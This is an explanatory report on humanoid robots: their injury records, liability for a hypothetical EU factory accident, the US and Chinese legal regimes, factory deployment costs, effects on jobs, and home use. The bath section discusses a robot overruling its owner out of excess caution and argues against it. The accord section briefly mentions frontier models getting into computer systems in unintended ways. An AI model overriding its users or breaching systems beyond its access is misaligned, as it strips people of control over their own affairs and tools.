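Robots killed people long before developers competed to build humanoids. In 1979 an industrial robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. Larry Layne, of the workplace-safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 2023 a robot at a produce centre in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it, and the news agency Yonhap reported that it had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. In Moscow in 2022, a chess-playing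 robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Most of the robots in these cases were built for a single purpose.

The safety record of humanoids is short and consists mostly of videos. In February 2025 a Unitree humanoid lurched towards spectators at a festival in China, and in 2026 another kicked a child at a demonstration. Robots at such events often follow a fixed routine or are controlled by a remote operator, so the kick is weak evidence about models that control robots autonomously. It is better evidence about crowd control, because the child was standing too close to the robot.

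None of these incidents can show how dangerous humanoids are, because nobody has published how long the robots had been running. The figure that matters is

injury rate = number of injuries ÷ hours of use near people

If one maker's robots injure ten people in a million hours and another's injure two in 50,000 hours, the second maker has four times the injury rate, even though the first has five times as many injuries and probably five times as much bad press.

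The number of injuries is uncertain too. When a robot kicks a child at a fair, a spectator films it, but a near miss in a laboratory may never become public. Databases can also mix injuries with other events. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, includes *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), although Gruendel describes near misses and test results, not injuries.

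If an average of 150,000 industrial robots were in use in the United States over the 26 years that Layne studied, which is only a guess, there was roughly one death per 95,000 robot-years. By the rule of three, humanoids would need about 285,000 robot-years without a death to show they were at least as safe. A fleet of 40,000 would take about seven years to accumulate that. The comparison is also imperfect because most of the industrial robots were behind fences.

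Less serious injuries are more common, so it would take much less time to estimate a useful rate for them, and Figure could start now. Adcock says the company has well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, according to Modern Robotics. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours a year, the campus would log about a million robot-hours, and Figure could publish that total along with every injury and near miss.

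## Who is responsible when a robot combines several companies' work

Figure builds its own robots and trains the model that controls them, so a person hurt by one knows which company to sue. Many other general-purpose robots combine one company's hardware with another's model, and after an accident each company can blame the other. Legal responsibility usually falls on whoever assembled the finished robot or later modified it. This approach works poorly for open models, because their developers may never learn who is using them.

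### One crushed hand

Suppose a car-parts plant in the European Union starts using a two-armed robot at its bracket bench in February 2027. A start-up downloaded an open model, trained it further on recordings of bracket work and sold the result to the plant. Another company made the body. A contractor bolted the body to a stand, connected the start-up's software and added a laser scanner, with its beam at waist height, that stops the arms when a person comes close.

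In April the start-up updates the robot over the internet so that it can pick up brackets it has dropped on the floor. In May a worker kneels to get a fallen bracket. The scanner fails to detect her, and an arm swings down and crushes her hand.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Nobody had tested the model near people | The original weights, until it published them | Nothing, because the licence rules out any warranty |
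| Start-up | The arms would now reach the floor | The altered model and its updates | A 99% success rate with brackets |
| Robot maker | How fast and hard the arms can move | The body and its built-in limits | The arms stop when a scanner signals |
| Installer | The scanner can't detect anyone below waist height | The layout and the risk assessment | A safe installation |
| Employer | Workers often knelt beside the running robot | Training, and whether the robot ran at all | A safe workplace |

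The accident happened because the start-up and the installer didn't tell each other what they knew. The start-up knew that the arms would reach the floor, and the installer knew that the scanner didn't cover the floor.

### Who pays the worker in Europe

The worker's first payments will usually come from insurance. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance covers treatment and part of the lost wages whoever was at fault. In return, she generally can't sue her employer unless it hurt her on purpose. She can still claim against the other companies.

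The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. A manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, and the directive counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to *EU Product Liability Directive*, an update from the law firm Reed Smith that mentions a recent correction to this date. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

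Many governments are late in writing the directive into national law. As the deadline approached, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the plant is in a country that misses the deadline, the worker can't sue a private company directly under the directive. She would have to sue under the country's existing law, which its courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

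The installer is probably the manufacturer of the finished robot, because it combined the body, model and scanner into one machine. The start-up is the manufacturer of a component, the altered model. If both are liable, the worker can claim her whole loss from either. The robot maker probably owes nothing, since its arms would have stopped if the scanner had signalled. (If the body had been defective and had come from outside the EU, she could also have claimed against its importer.)

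Without help, the worker would find it very hard to prove a defect in a model with billions of parameters. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists two new forms of help: access to evidence and presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut. A court can order the start-up to disclose its test records and presume a defect if the start-up refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that a defect is likely.

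Suppose her loss is €300,000 and a court holds the installer and the start-up equally responsible. If the start-up has only €40,000 left, the installer pays the other €260,000. The installer could have to pay the full €300,000 if it agreed in advance not to recover compensation from the start-up, which the directive allows when the start-up is a small software company. Installers therefore have reason to be careful about which start-ups they work with and what they sign.

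The employer's behaviour doesn't reduce what the manufacturers owe her, but her own behaviour might. If she had ignored clear training to stop the robot before kneeling, a court could cut her compensation. But her supervisors had watched people kneel for weeks and done nothing, so a large cut seems unlikely.

### Who has to check the robot

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, reduce them and declare that the machine meets the requirements, all before the robot starts work. In this case, the manufacturer is probably the installer. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

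The regulation also covers later changes, including software changes. A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever it changed. A modification is substantial, roughly, if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require new protection. The April update fits this description well, because an arm that reaches the floor needs a scanner that covers the floor. The start-up should therefore have had the risks assessed again before sending the update.

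If the installer had agreed to accept such updates, however, it would remain liable for a defect that one introduced, because the Product Liability Directive treats an update that the manufacturer authorised as within the manufacturer's control. The start-up could also be liable, as the maker of the defective component.

An independent body must examine a machine that uses machine learning only if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. In this robot, an ordinary scanner performs the safety function and the model only moves brackets. The installer can therefore assess the whole robot without an independent examination, even though the model's movement caused the injury. The regulation also requires machines to keep a record of their safety software versions for five years, but that record could cover the scanner's program and leave out the model.

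The EU's AI Act was going to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July. The machinery change was added late and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace-safety standards.

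Machinery makers now have to follow only the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has to add AI requirements to it. In principle, this spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply. The accident at the bracket bench happens between those two dates.

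The AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover this model even in 2028. The Act mainly treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. A model that only moves brackets may not qualify, even if it can swing an arm hard enough to hurt someone.

### Open, restricted and remotely updated models

The developer of the open model has the strongest defence in this case. It didn't know about the plant, and the dangerous movement came from the start-up's training. The Product Liability Directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a robot model would probably qualify.

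NVIDIA is a harder case because its free GR00T weights help it sell chips, so a court might decide that publishing them is commercial. A model might also not count as open-source if its licence forbids some uses, and it isn't settled whether a file of weights alone counts as software. If a court held NVIDIA liable for a defect in the original weights, the licence's disclaimer wouldn't protect it from the worker's claim, because she never agreed to it and the directive doesn't allow companies to exclude their liability to injured people.

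Restricting access to a model tends to increase the developer's responsibility. Google DeepMind knows which robots use its vision-language-action models, and it can set conditions in its partners' contracts, such as a ban on working near people without a certified scanner. But if a partner reports near misses and DeepMind does nothing, it can't claim it was unaware of the danger. This could give developers a perverse incentive to publish their models and avoid finding out how they are used. Courts could reduce that incentive by considering what a developer should have foreseen as well as what it knew.

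Remote updates extend responsibility past the day of sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect came from something within the manufacturer's control, either an update or the lack of a security or safety update. A developer that updates a reasoning model on its own servers should therefore at least tell the installer what changed and keep the old version available until someone has tested the new one.

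### The same accident in the United States

An American worker injured by a robot would get workers' compensation from her employer's insurance but usually couldn't sue the employer, so her lawyers would look for other companies to sue. After a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015, her husband sued five companies that he said had helped build or install the production line.

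Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the answer would depend partly on where the plant is. States generally hold sellers liable for defects in manufacture, design or warnings. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a company that supplies a sound component is liable only if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and this made the product defective. This rule would protect the developer of the open model, but it gives less protection to a company that helps adapt its model to a particular robot.

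American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app, but the ruling was early and concerned a very different kind of software. The worker has a simpler argument, because a robot with a model inside it is plainly a physical product.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace rules, has no specific standard for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and on employers' duty to remove recognised serious hazards. OSHA can also cite a contractor that creates a hazard for another company's employees, so it might cite both the plant and the installer. The fines are small for companies of this size. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and about ten times that for a wilful one.

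### China's standards

In February 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, including a part on safety and ethics. It is mainly a plan for which standards to write. Chinese standards can be mandatory or recommended, and a recommended standard binds a company mostly when a contract or another rule refers to it.

China's industry bodies have moved faster on companionship robots. In July 2026 two of them issued an initiative calling for ethical boundaries, days after the robot maker UBTech unveiled a line of lifelike humanoids, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The initiative isn't law and wouldn't help an injured factory worker.

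Her claim would depend on China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. It lets an injured person claim from either the manufacturer or the seller of a defective product. If one of them pays for a defect that the other was responsible for, it can recover the money. The code also requires companies to warn customers or recall a product when they discover a defect after selling it. The developer of an open model could warn the public but couldn't contact every user.

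### Does the White House Accord cover robots?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection for "frontier models": internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members.

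In December, the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

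Most robot models probably fall outside the accord. The dangers Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways, which are different from a robot arm hitting someone. A separate federal framework from August also uses the term "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. GR00T 2 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 are far too specialised to fit that description.

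Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon probably does fit. If Argon directed a robot, Google's auditor might examine how well the model resists malicious instructions, but would have no obvious reason to measure how far the robot's arm reaches. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is less clear because Google built it on a smaller general model. Google and NVIDIA could still choose to include their robot models, and the scope of their audits will show whether they have.

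The accord would have done little for the worker even if it had covered every robot model. The start-up, the robot maker and the installer would not have signed it. An auditor at the model's developer would have checked the original weights, not the start-up's modified copy. The signatories say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). But the start-up's model and the installer's scanner each worked as its maker intended, and the danger came from combining them.

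### Do rules slow deployment or speed it up?

Critics of regulation worry most about duplicated work. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach partly to avoid this. The cost of an assessment also falls hardest on small companies. If an outside test costs $150,000, it adds $7,500 to the price of each robot for a company that sells 20, but only $75 for one that sells 2,000. And if every update needs a new test, a developer may leave a known fault in place for months. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord's self-regulation "in many ways a positive step".

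The other side argues that people buy more of a technology they trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord's audits as a way to build public confidence. Clear rules can also save work. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that until the EU publishes harmonised standards for machinery, manufacturers must assess risks against current technical knowledge to avoid liability. A small installer may find it harder to work out how to do this for a neural network than to follow a detailed standard.

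Insurance is where confidence has a price. Suppose an average injury claim costs $500,000 and a robot has worked for 200 robot-years without one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its claim rate is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5% a year. A cautious insurer that charged for this upper bound would want

0.015 × $500,000 = $7,500 per robot per year

After 20,000 robot-years without a claim, the same calculation gives $75. For a $100,000 humanoid that earns its owner $20,000 a year, an annual premium of $7,500 would raise the payback time from five years to eight, while $75 would make almost no difference.

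Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. The wording is broad enough that an insurer could try to apply it to a robot model that generates movements from noise. A plant manager who buys a robot should therefore check the liability policies of the plant, the start-up and the installer for these exclusions.

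Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different rules in mind. A duty to report hours of use, injuries and software versions would cost a robot maker little and would give insurers the figures they need, so it would probably speed up deployment in factories. Requiring an outside assessment of every new version of a model would probably slow it down, especially for start-ups. For the bracket bench, it would have been enough, and cheaper, to require the installer's approval before anyone sent an update that changed where the arms could go.

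## Robots in factories and warehouses

Factories and warehouses will probably be the first places to use general-purpose robots in large numbers, but few of these robots do regular work there yet. Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid company, but its best-known site has only three robots.

### Why factories come first

A factory removes many of the things that make robots fail. The bracket bench has the same six types of bracket every day, and a locked door keeps out children and pets. Workers can learn where to stand and how to stop the arms. A robot's value is also much easier to judge in a factory than in a home, because the plant already pays someone to do the job and a manager can soon tell whether the robot saves money.

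Factories and warehouses also suit single-purpose machines, which are usually faster and cheaper than general-purpose robots. At Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, vehicles go through many steps without a person in sight, although people still do crucial jobs (Hansen, 2026, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*). In most car plants, people do the work that changes often, involves floppy or awkward parts, or takes only a few minutes at a time. A single-purpose machine that runs for ten minutes a day rarely pays for itself, but a general-purpose robot that could do forty such jobs might.

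A general-purpose robot needs a variety of tasks to beat a special-purpose machine, and today it rarely gets many. Digit's main job at GXO, an American company that runs warehouses for other businesses, is to lift plastic boxes called totes off mobile robots and put them on conveyors. A fixed arm could probably do that faster. Digit's advantage is that GXO doesn't have to rebuild the site around it and can move it elsewhere if a customer leaves.

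### Which robots are at work

Companies use "deployment" loosely, including for trials. The table gives the stage each project had reached by early December 2026, or at the last report.

| Robot and site | Work | Number of robots | Published results | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at GXO, Georgia | Moving totes | 3 | More than 100,000 totes, about 98% accuracy | Regular work |
| Digit at Schaeffler, US | Handling parts | 3 or 8 | None | Regular work |
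| Digit at Toyota, Canada | Handling parts | 7 under contract | None | Installing the first 3 in April |
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet metal | Not disclosed | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Finished pilot |
| Figure 03 at BMW, South Carolina | Sorting parts into order | Not disclosed | None | Demonstration |
| Atlas at Hyundai, Georgia | Sorting parts into order | Not disclosed | None | Training, with work planned for 2028 |
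| Optimus at Tesla | Various | Not disclosed | None | Research and development in January |
| GR00T 2 at Foxconn | Making servers | Not disclosed | None | Unclear |

None of these companies has published how often people had to intervene.

The Digit counts come from Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis of Agility's filings and announcements. Nexithon calls GXO the only customer-confirmed deployment. That seems too strict, because Schaeffler, a German parts maker, has also said three Digits work in its American plants. Agility's slides put the number at eight.

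GXO began a trial of Agility's humanoid robot Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). In November 2025, about 17 months into the contract, Agility announced that its robots had moved 100,000 totes at the GXO site. If the site ran 21 days a month, the robots moved about 280 totes a day. A person moving one tote every ten seconds would move that many in about 47 minutes. The robots may be much faster than this average while they are running, but neither company has published how many hours they ran at the site.

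Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customers, the equivalent of 16 robots doing a year of two-shift work. Its revenue also suggests a small fleet. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, which is what it would earn from renting out only three or four robots at the rate it plans to charge for its next model, Digit 5.

The orders are far larger. Agility advertises more than $300 million of them for Digit 5, but they come from one customer with ties to the company, cover 1,000 robots and depend on Agility meeting certain milestones. Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November. GXO plans to put the current Digit in two more warehouses (Peachey, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, 2026). It has also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years,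 but this depends on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). A repeat order is good evidence that GXO finds Digit useful, but its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects to wait another couple of years for one.

Figure has published more about its robots' pace. humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics* gives the company's data for Figure 02, which loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped BMW produce more than 30,000 cars. That is about three parts per car, and an average of

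1,250 × 3,600 ÷ 30,000 = 150 seconds per car

Figure's target was 84 seconds. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, or it may have been slow. Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct placements per shift and no interventions, and news reports sometimes present these targets as results.

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, calls those 11 months a "deployment", while BMW Group calls them a pilot. The newer Figure 03 has a harder job at the same plant. According to The Robot Report, it has to pick unsorted parts out of large containers and put them on a trolley in order. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes this as a first demonstration.

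Atlas, the humanoid from Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, is at an earlier stage, although Hyundai plans to use 25,000 units. Staff in Georgia are still training it by teleoperation, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Hyundai expects it to start sorting parts in 2028 and to assemble them by 2030. The headline of The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) refers to a robot "deployed" to a semiconductor factory, but the article describes real-world testing.

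Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies, said in 2025 that it planned to use humanoids at its Houston plant, which makes servers for NVIDIA. Docca doesn't say whether the Houston plant is where Foxconn is applying GR00T 2. Foxconn also led a $200 million investment in Agility, so it could profit from humanoids as a maker, an investor and a user.

China has far more humanoids, but it isn't clear how many of them do factory work. In November 2025, UBTech began delivering hundreds of its Walker S2 factory humanoids. Several of its largest orders that year came from data-collection centres, where robots practise factory tasks to generate training data rather than to produce goods. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. But Counterpoint put manufacturing at only 13% of global shipments, most of them Chinese, in the first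 half of 2026. Fang's estimate may include robots that factories bought for trials or data collection.

The Chinese government wants to be able to deploy on the order of 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, which could encourage companies to install robots before they are useful. But some narrow trials have gone well. Nexithon Technologies reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. By the rule of three, an error-free run of that length implies a failure rate below about 1 in 760, if later shifts resemble the trial.

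### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility's planned prices allow a fairly realistic estimate of a robot's cost. The company would charge about $200,000 for a Digit 5, $20,000 to install it and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). It assumes the robot lasts five years.

Suppose the robot works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and one worker on $30 an hour watches four robots. Suppose also that it works half as fast as a person. UBTech said in early 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person at tasks such as stacking boxes, so this is generous for current robots. The cost of getting one hour of a person's work out of the robot is then

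[(price ÷ years + yearly maintenance) ÷ yearly hours + supervision per hour] ÷ work rate

= [($220,000 ÷ 5 + $36,000) ÷ 4,000 + $7.50] ÷ 0.5 = $55

| Change to one assumption | Cost of one hour of a person's work |
|---|---|
| No change | $55 |
| Robot runs three shifts, or 6,000 hours a year | $42 |
| Price halves, or the robot lasts ten years | $44 |
| Maintenance costs half as much | $46 |
| One worker watches eight robots | $47.50 |
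| Robot works as fast as a person | $27.50 |
| Robot works a quarter as fast as a person | $110 |

The work rate is the only assumption in the table that brings the cost below the $30 the plant pays a person. A slow robot still loses money at half the price, because the plant has to buy and supervise two to replace one worker.

Higher wages also lower the speed at which the robot breaks even. Where labour costs $30 an hour, it must work at 92% of a person's speed, but at $60 it needs only 58%, even though its supervisor also earns twice as much. High-wage car plants therefore have more reason to buy humanoids than warehouses do.

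Renting is harder to justify. Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 installation fee, or $535,000 over five years. On two shifts, that comes to about $34 an hour including supervision, so a rented Digit 5 would lose money replacing a worker paid $30 an hour, even if it worked as fast. But the customer can return a rented robot that performs poorly.

Hyundai is more optimistic about Atlas, a $130,000 robot that it expects to pay for itself within two years, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). If Atlas needed as much maintenance and supervision as the Digit 5 in this example, meeting that target would require it to work about 9% faster than a person paid $30 an hour, or at about two-thirds the speed of a person paid $60. Hyundai's estimate is therefore believable for a good robot in a high-wage plant, but not for a robot that works at half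 a person's speed.

A special-purpose machine is much cheaper than a humanoid if the task stays the same. Suppose a fixed arm with its fixtures costs $150,000, needs $10,000 of maintenance a year and works at a person's speed without a supervisor. Over ten years it costs $6.25 an hour. If the task changes after a year and the plant has to scrap the installation, the cost rises to $40 an hour, which is still less than the half-speed humanoid's $55. The half-speed humanoid is cheaper only if the task changes more often than about every nine months, and a full-speed one only if it changes more often than every 18 months. In practice a plant can reuse most of an industrial arm, so the task would have to change even more often for a humanoid to be cheaper. However, the calculation assumes that one task fills both shifts, and a humanoid makes most sense where no single task would keep a machine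 busy that long.

### Injuries and jobs

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that repeated heavy lifting injures warehouse workers and drives them to quit, and that America had about 1.1 million unfilled warehouse jobs of this kind. "Nobody wants these jobs," she said. Johnson's company sells robots, and higher pay might fill some of the jobs, but research on older kinds of robots at least partly supports what she says about injuries.

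Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared American regions with more and fewer industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers each year. The more exposed regions also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which may reflect lost jobs.

Warehouse robots have had a more mixed effect on injuries. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Mobile robots brought the shelves to the workers, who walked less but repeated the same motions faster. People who have to keep up with a humanoid at a workbench could be injured in a similar way, though today's humanoids are too slow to set that pace.

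Studies of how industrial robots affect jobs have found different results in different countries. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found that in the United States from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found no overall loss of jobs, because job growth in services offset losses in manufacturing. German workers in factories with more robots were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. Young people found fewer openings, a loss that is easy to miss because it involves no dismissals.

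These studies cover fast machines that mostly work behind fences, so they are weak evidence about humanoids. Under the assumptions in the cost example, a half-speed humanoid on two shifts does 2,000 hours of a person's work a year, or one full-time job. It also needs 1,000 hours of a supervisor's time, or half a job. Hyundai's 25,000 Atlases would then eliminate about 12,500 jobs, net of the supervisors' jobs. Working at a person's full speed would make the robots profitable, but it would also raise the net loss to 37,500 jobs, because they would do twice the work with the same number of supervisors.

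Johnson said warehouse workers were becoming robot managers. Some will become managers, but if one worker watches four full-speed robots, there is only one such job for every four that the robots take over.

### Bargaining at Hyundai

The biggest labour dispute involving humanoids so far has been in South Korea, although Hyundai plans to use Atlas first in Georgia. When the company presented the robot in January 2026, its Korean union said no Atlas would start work without workers' agreement. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that by June the union was preparing to use a strike to win job protections.

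Partial strikes followed in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the lost production at about 55,200 vehicles.

It is unclear how much of the dispute was about robots. Carscoops writes that workers walked out over fears for their jobs, and Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls new technology one of the key issues. But a Korean report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026), lists the disputed points as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the return of dismissed workers, without mentioning robots. The settlement suggests money mattered more. Members got a raise, bonuses and shares that the union valued at around 40 million won each (about $29,000). On robots, Hyundai promised to share information about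 new technology and work with employees on the changes. None of these reports mentions a veto.

Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. The union has 39,638 members. If they work for 35 years on average, about 1,100 leave each year, so 500 hires would replace less than half of one year's departures. Unless Hyundai hires others too, its Korean workforce could shrink without dismissals, much as Dauth and colleagues found in Germany.

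One of the union's demands was a fixed monthly salary instead of hourly pay, so that workers wouldn't earn less if robots reduced their hours. Hyundai and the union were still reviewing the idea in July. A fixed salary would protect current workers well, but it wouldn't help people Hyundai would have hired if it weren't using robots. Hyundai would also save less by using robots, so it might introduce them more slowly.

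### What faster deployment would strain

Safety approval would probably come under strain first. According to Quartz (2026), the current Digit works in areas separate from people, while Digit 5 is meant to work alongside them. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, argues that a lack of intelligence or dexterity isn't what keeps humanoids out of most workplaces. A plant can fence off a humanoid today, but the robot then can't walk between jobs, which is its main advantage over a fixed machine. The standard for balancing robots is unfinished, so each plant has to judge for itself whether a humanoid is safe near its staff, and a company that has promised investors hundreds of robots will want that decision made quickly.

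Maintenance would come next. Atlas has 56 joints. If each joint failed once in 50,000 hours on average, which is only a guess, a robot working 4,000 hours a year would need

56 × 4,000 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 4.5 joint repairs a year

A fleet of 1,000 robots would need about 18 repairs every working day, not counting repairs to hands, batteries and cameras. Few technicians have experience with them, and a plant that depends on the robots can't wait a week for a technician to arrive. The repairs would also make parts scarce, because the maker would need the same joints to build new robots.

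Manufacturing could also slow deployment. Agility forecasts that it will build about 800 Digit 5s in 2027, roughly 80 times as many as it had built by November 2026, although it doesn't expect to put the robot on general sale until the end of 2027. Its Oregon factory can in principle make 10,000 a year, so the forecast depends more on suppliers and customers' approval than on factory capacity.

Retraining is easier to plan because Hyundai has announced its first use of Atlas two years ahead. With one supervisor for every four robots on each of two shifts, 25,000 Atlas robots would need 12,500 supervisors who can free a jammed gripper and decide when to shut a robot down. Hyundai could train many of its assembly workers for this, but only at the plants where the robots arrive.

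## Robots in homes

Companies have started taking orders for home humanoids, but a family that buys one will usually have nobody who knows how to free a jammed gripper or when to shut the robot down. Hyundai, by contrast, has two years to train people to supervise its robots. In the best-known independent test of a home humanoid, by a Wall Street Journal reporter, a person controlled the robot the whole time.

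### Why homes are harder than factories

The bracket bench has six types of bracket, which stay in their bins, whereas a living room may contain hundreds of objects, and a child can move many of them in a morning. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* notes that furniture leaves only narrow paths and that soft items such as towels and pillows are hard to handle.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes adapting to new objects and rooms as the main obstacle for household robots. An owner who buys a different duvet won't want to retrain the robot. The review rates speed as much less important, because a robot that takes 30 minutes to fold the laundry still saves time if its owner can do something else meanwhile.

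But the owner can do something else while the robot works only if it is safe without supervision. A factory can fence off a robot and tell workers where to stand. At home, a toddler may sit down behind the robot's feet, or a dog may pull on the towel it is folding. The only person who sees the problem may be a young child or someone with dementia, who may not be able to help. Freezing when something goes wrong is also worse at home, where a stuck robot may block a hallway until someone comes back in the evening.

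### Running a bath

Rachman and colleagues use a request for a "nice and toasty" bath as an example. If the request came from an 84-year-old woman who lives alone, her robot would have to see whether the plug is in, which way the taps turn, and whether there is a wet towel where she will step. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands of 1X's home robot, NEO, resist water and can sense touch. To run a bath, a robot also needs a thermometer, because ordinary cameras can't measure how hot the water is.

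If the hot tap runs at 60°C and the cold tap at 15°C, the temperature of the bath is

(litres of hot × 60 + litres of cold × 15) ÷ total litres

A bath with 56 litres of hot water and 44 of cold is about 40 degrees, which is pleasant. With 70 litres of hot and 30 of cold, it is 46.5 degrees. British safety guidance treats bathwater above 44 degrees as a scalding risk for vulnerable people, so a fairly small mistake with the taps is dangerous.

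A robot filling a bath should run the cold water first. If it runs the hot water first and then loses its network connection, the bath contains water at 60°C, which can severely burn an adult in about five seconds. The tap also keeps running if the robot stops responding, so the robot has to be able to turn off both taps after a fault.

The robot also has to judge whether a bath is a good idea. If she felt dizzy this morning or needed help getting out last time, it should ask her about that and perhaps offer to phone her daughter.

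The robot should refuse to make the water dangerously hot. It should also refuse to lift her into the bath unless someone has shown that it can do so safely. A woman who slipped and grabbed a robot as light as NEO would probably pull it over. But the robot shouldn't stop her from bathing alone. She is an adult in her own home, and few people would want to live with a machine that overruled them whenever it detected a risk.

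Some of this doesn't need AI. A plumber can fit a valve that limits the water temperature, and it works whether a person or a robot turns the tap.

### What is on sale and on trial

| Robot | Price | Status | Work done without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Advance orders, with American deliveries promised for 2026 | None in the October 2025 press test |
| Figure 03 | Not on sale to households | Company tests in 30 homes | 56% of trials |
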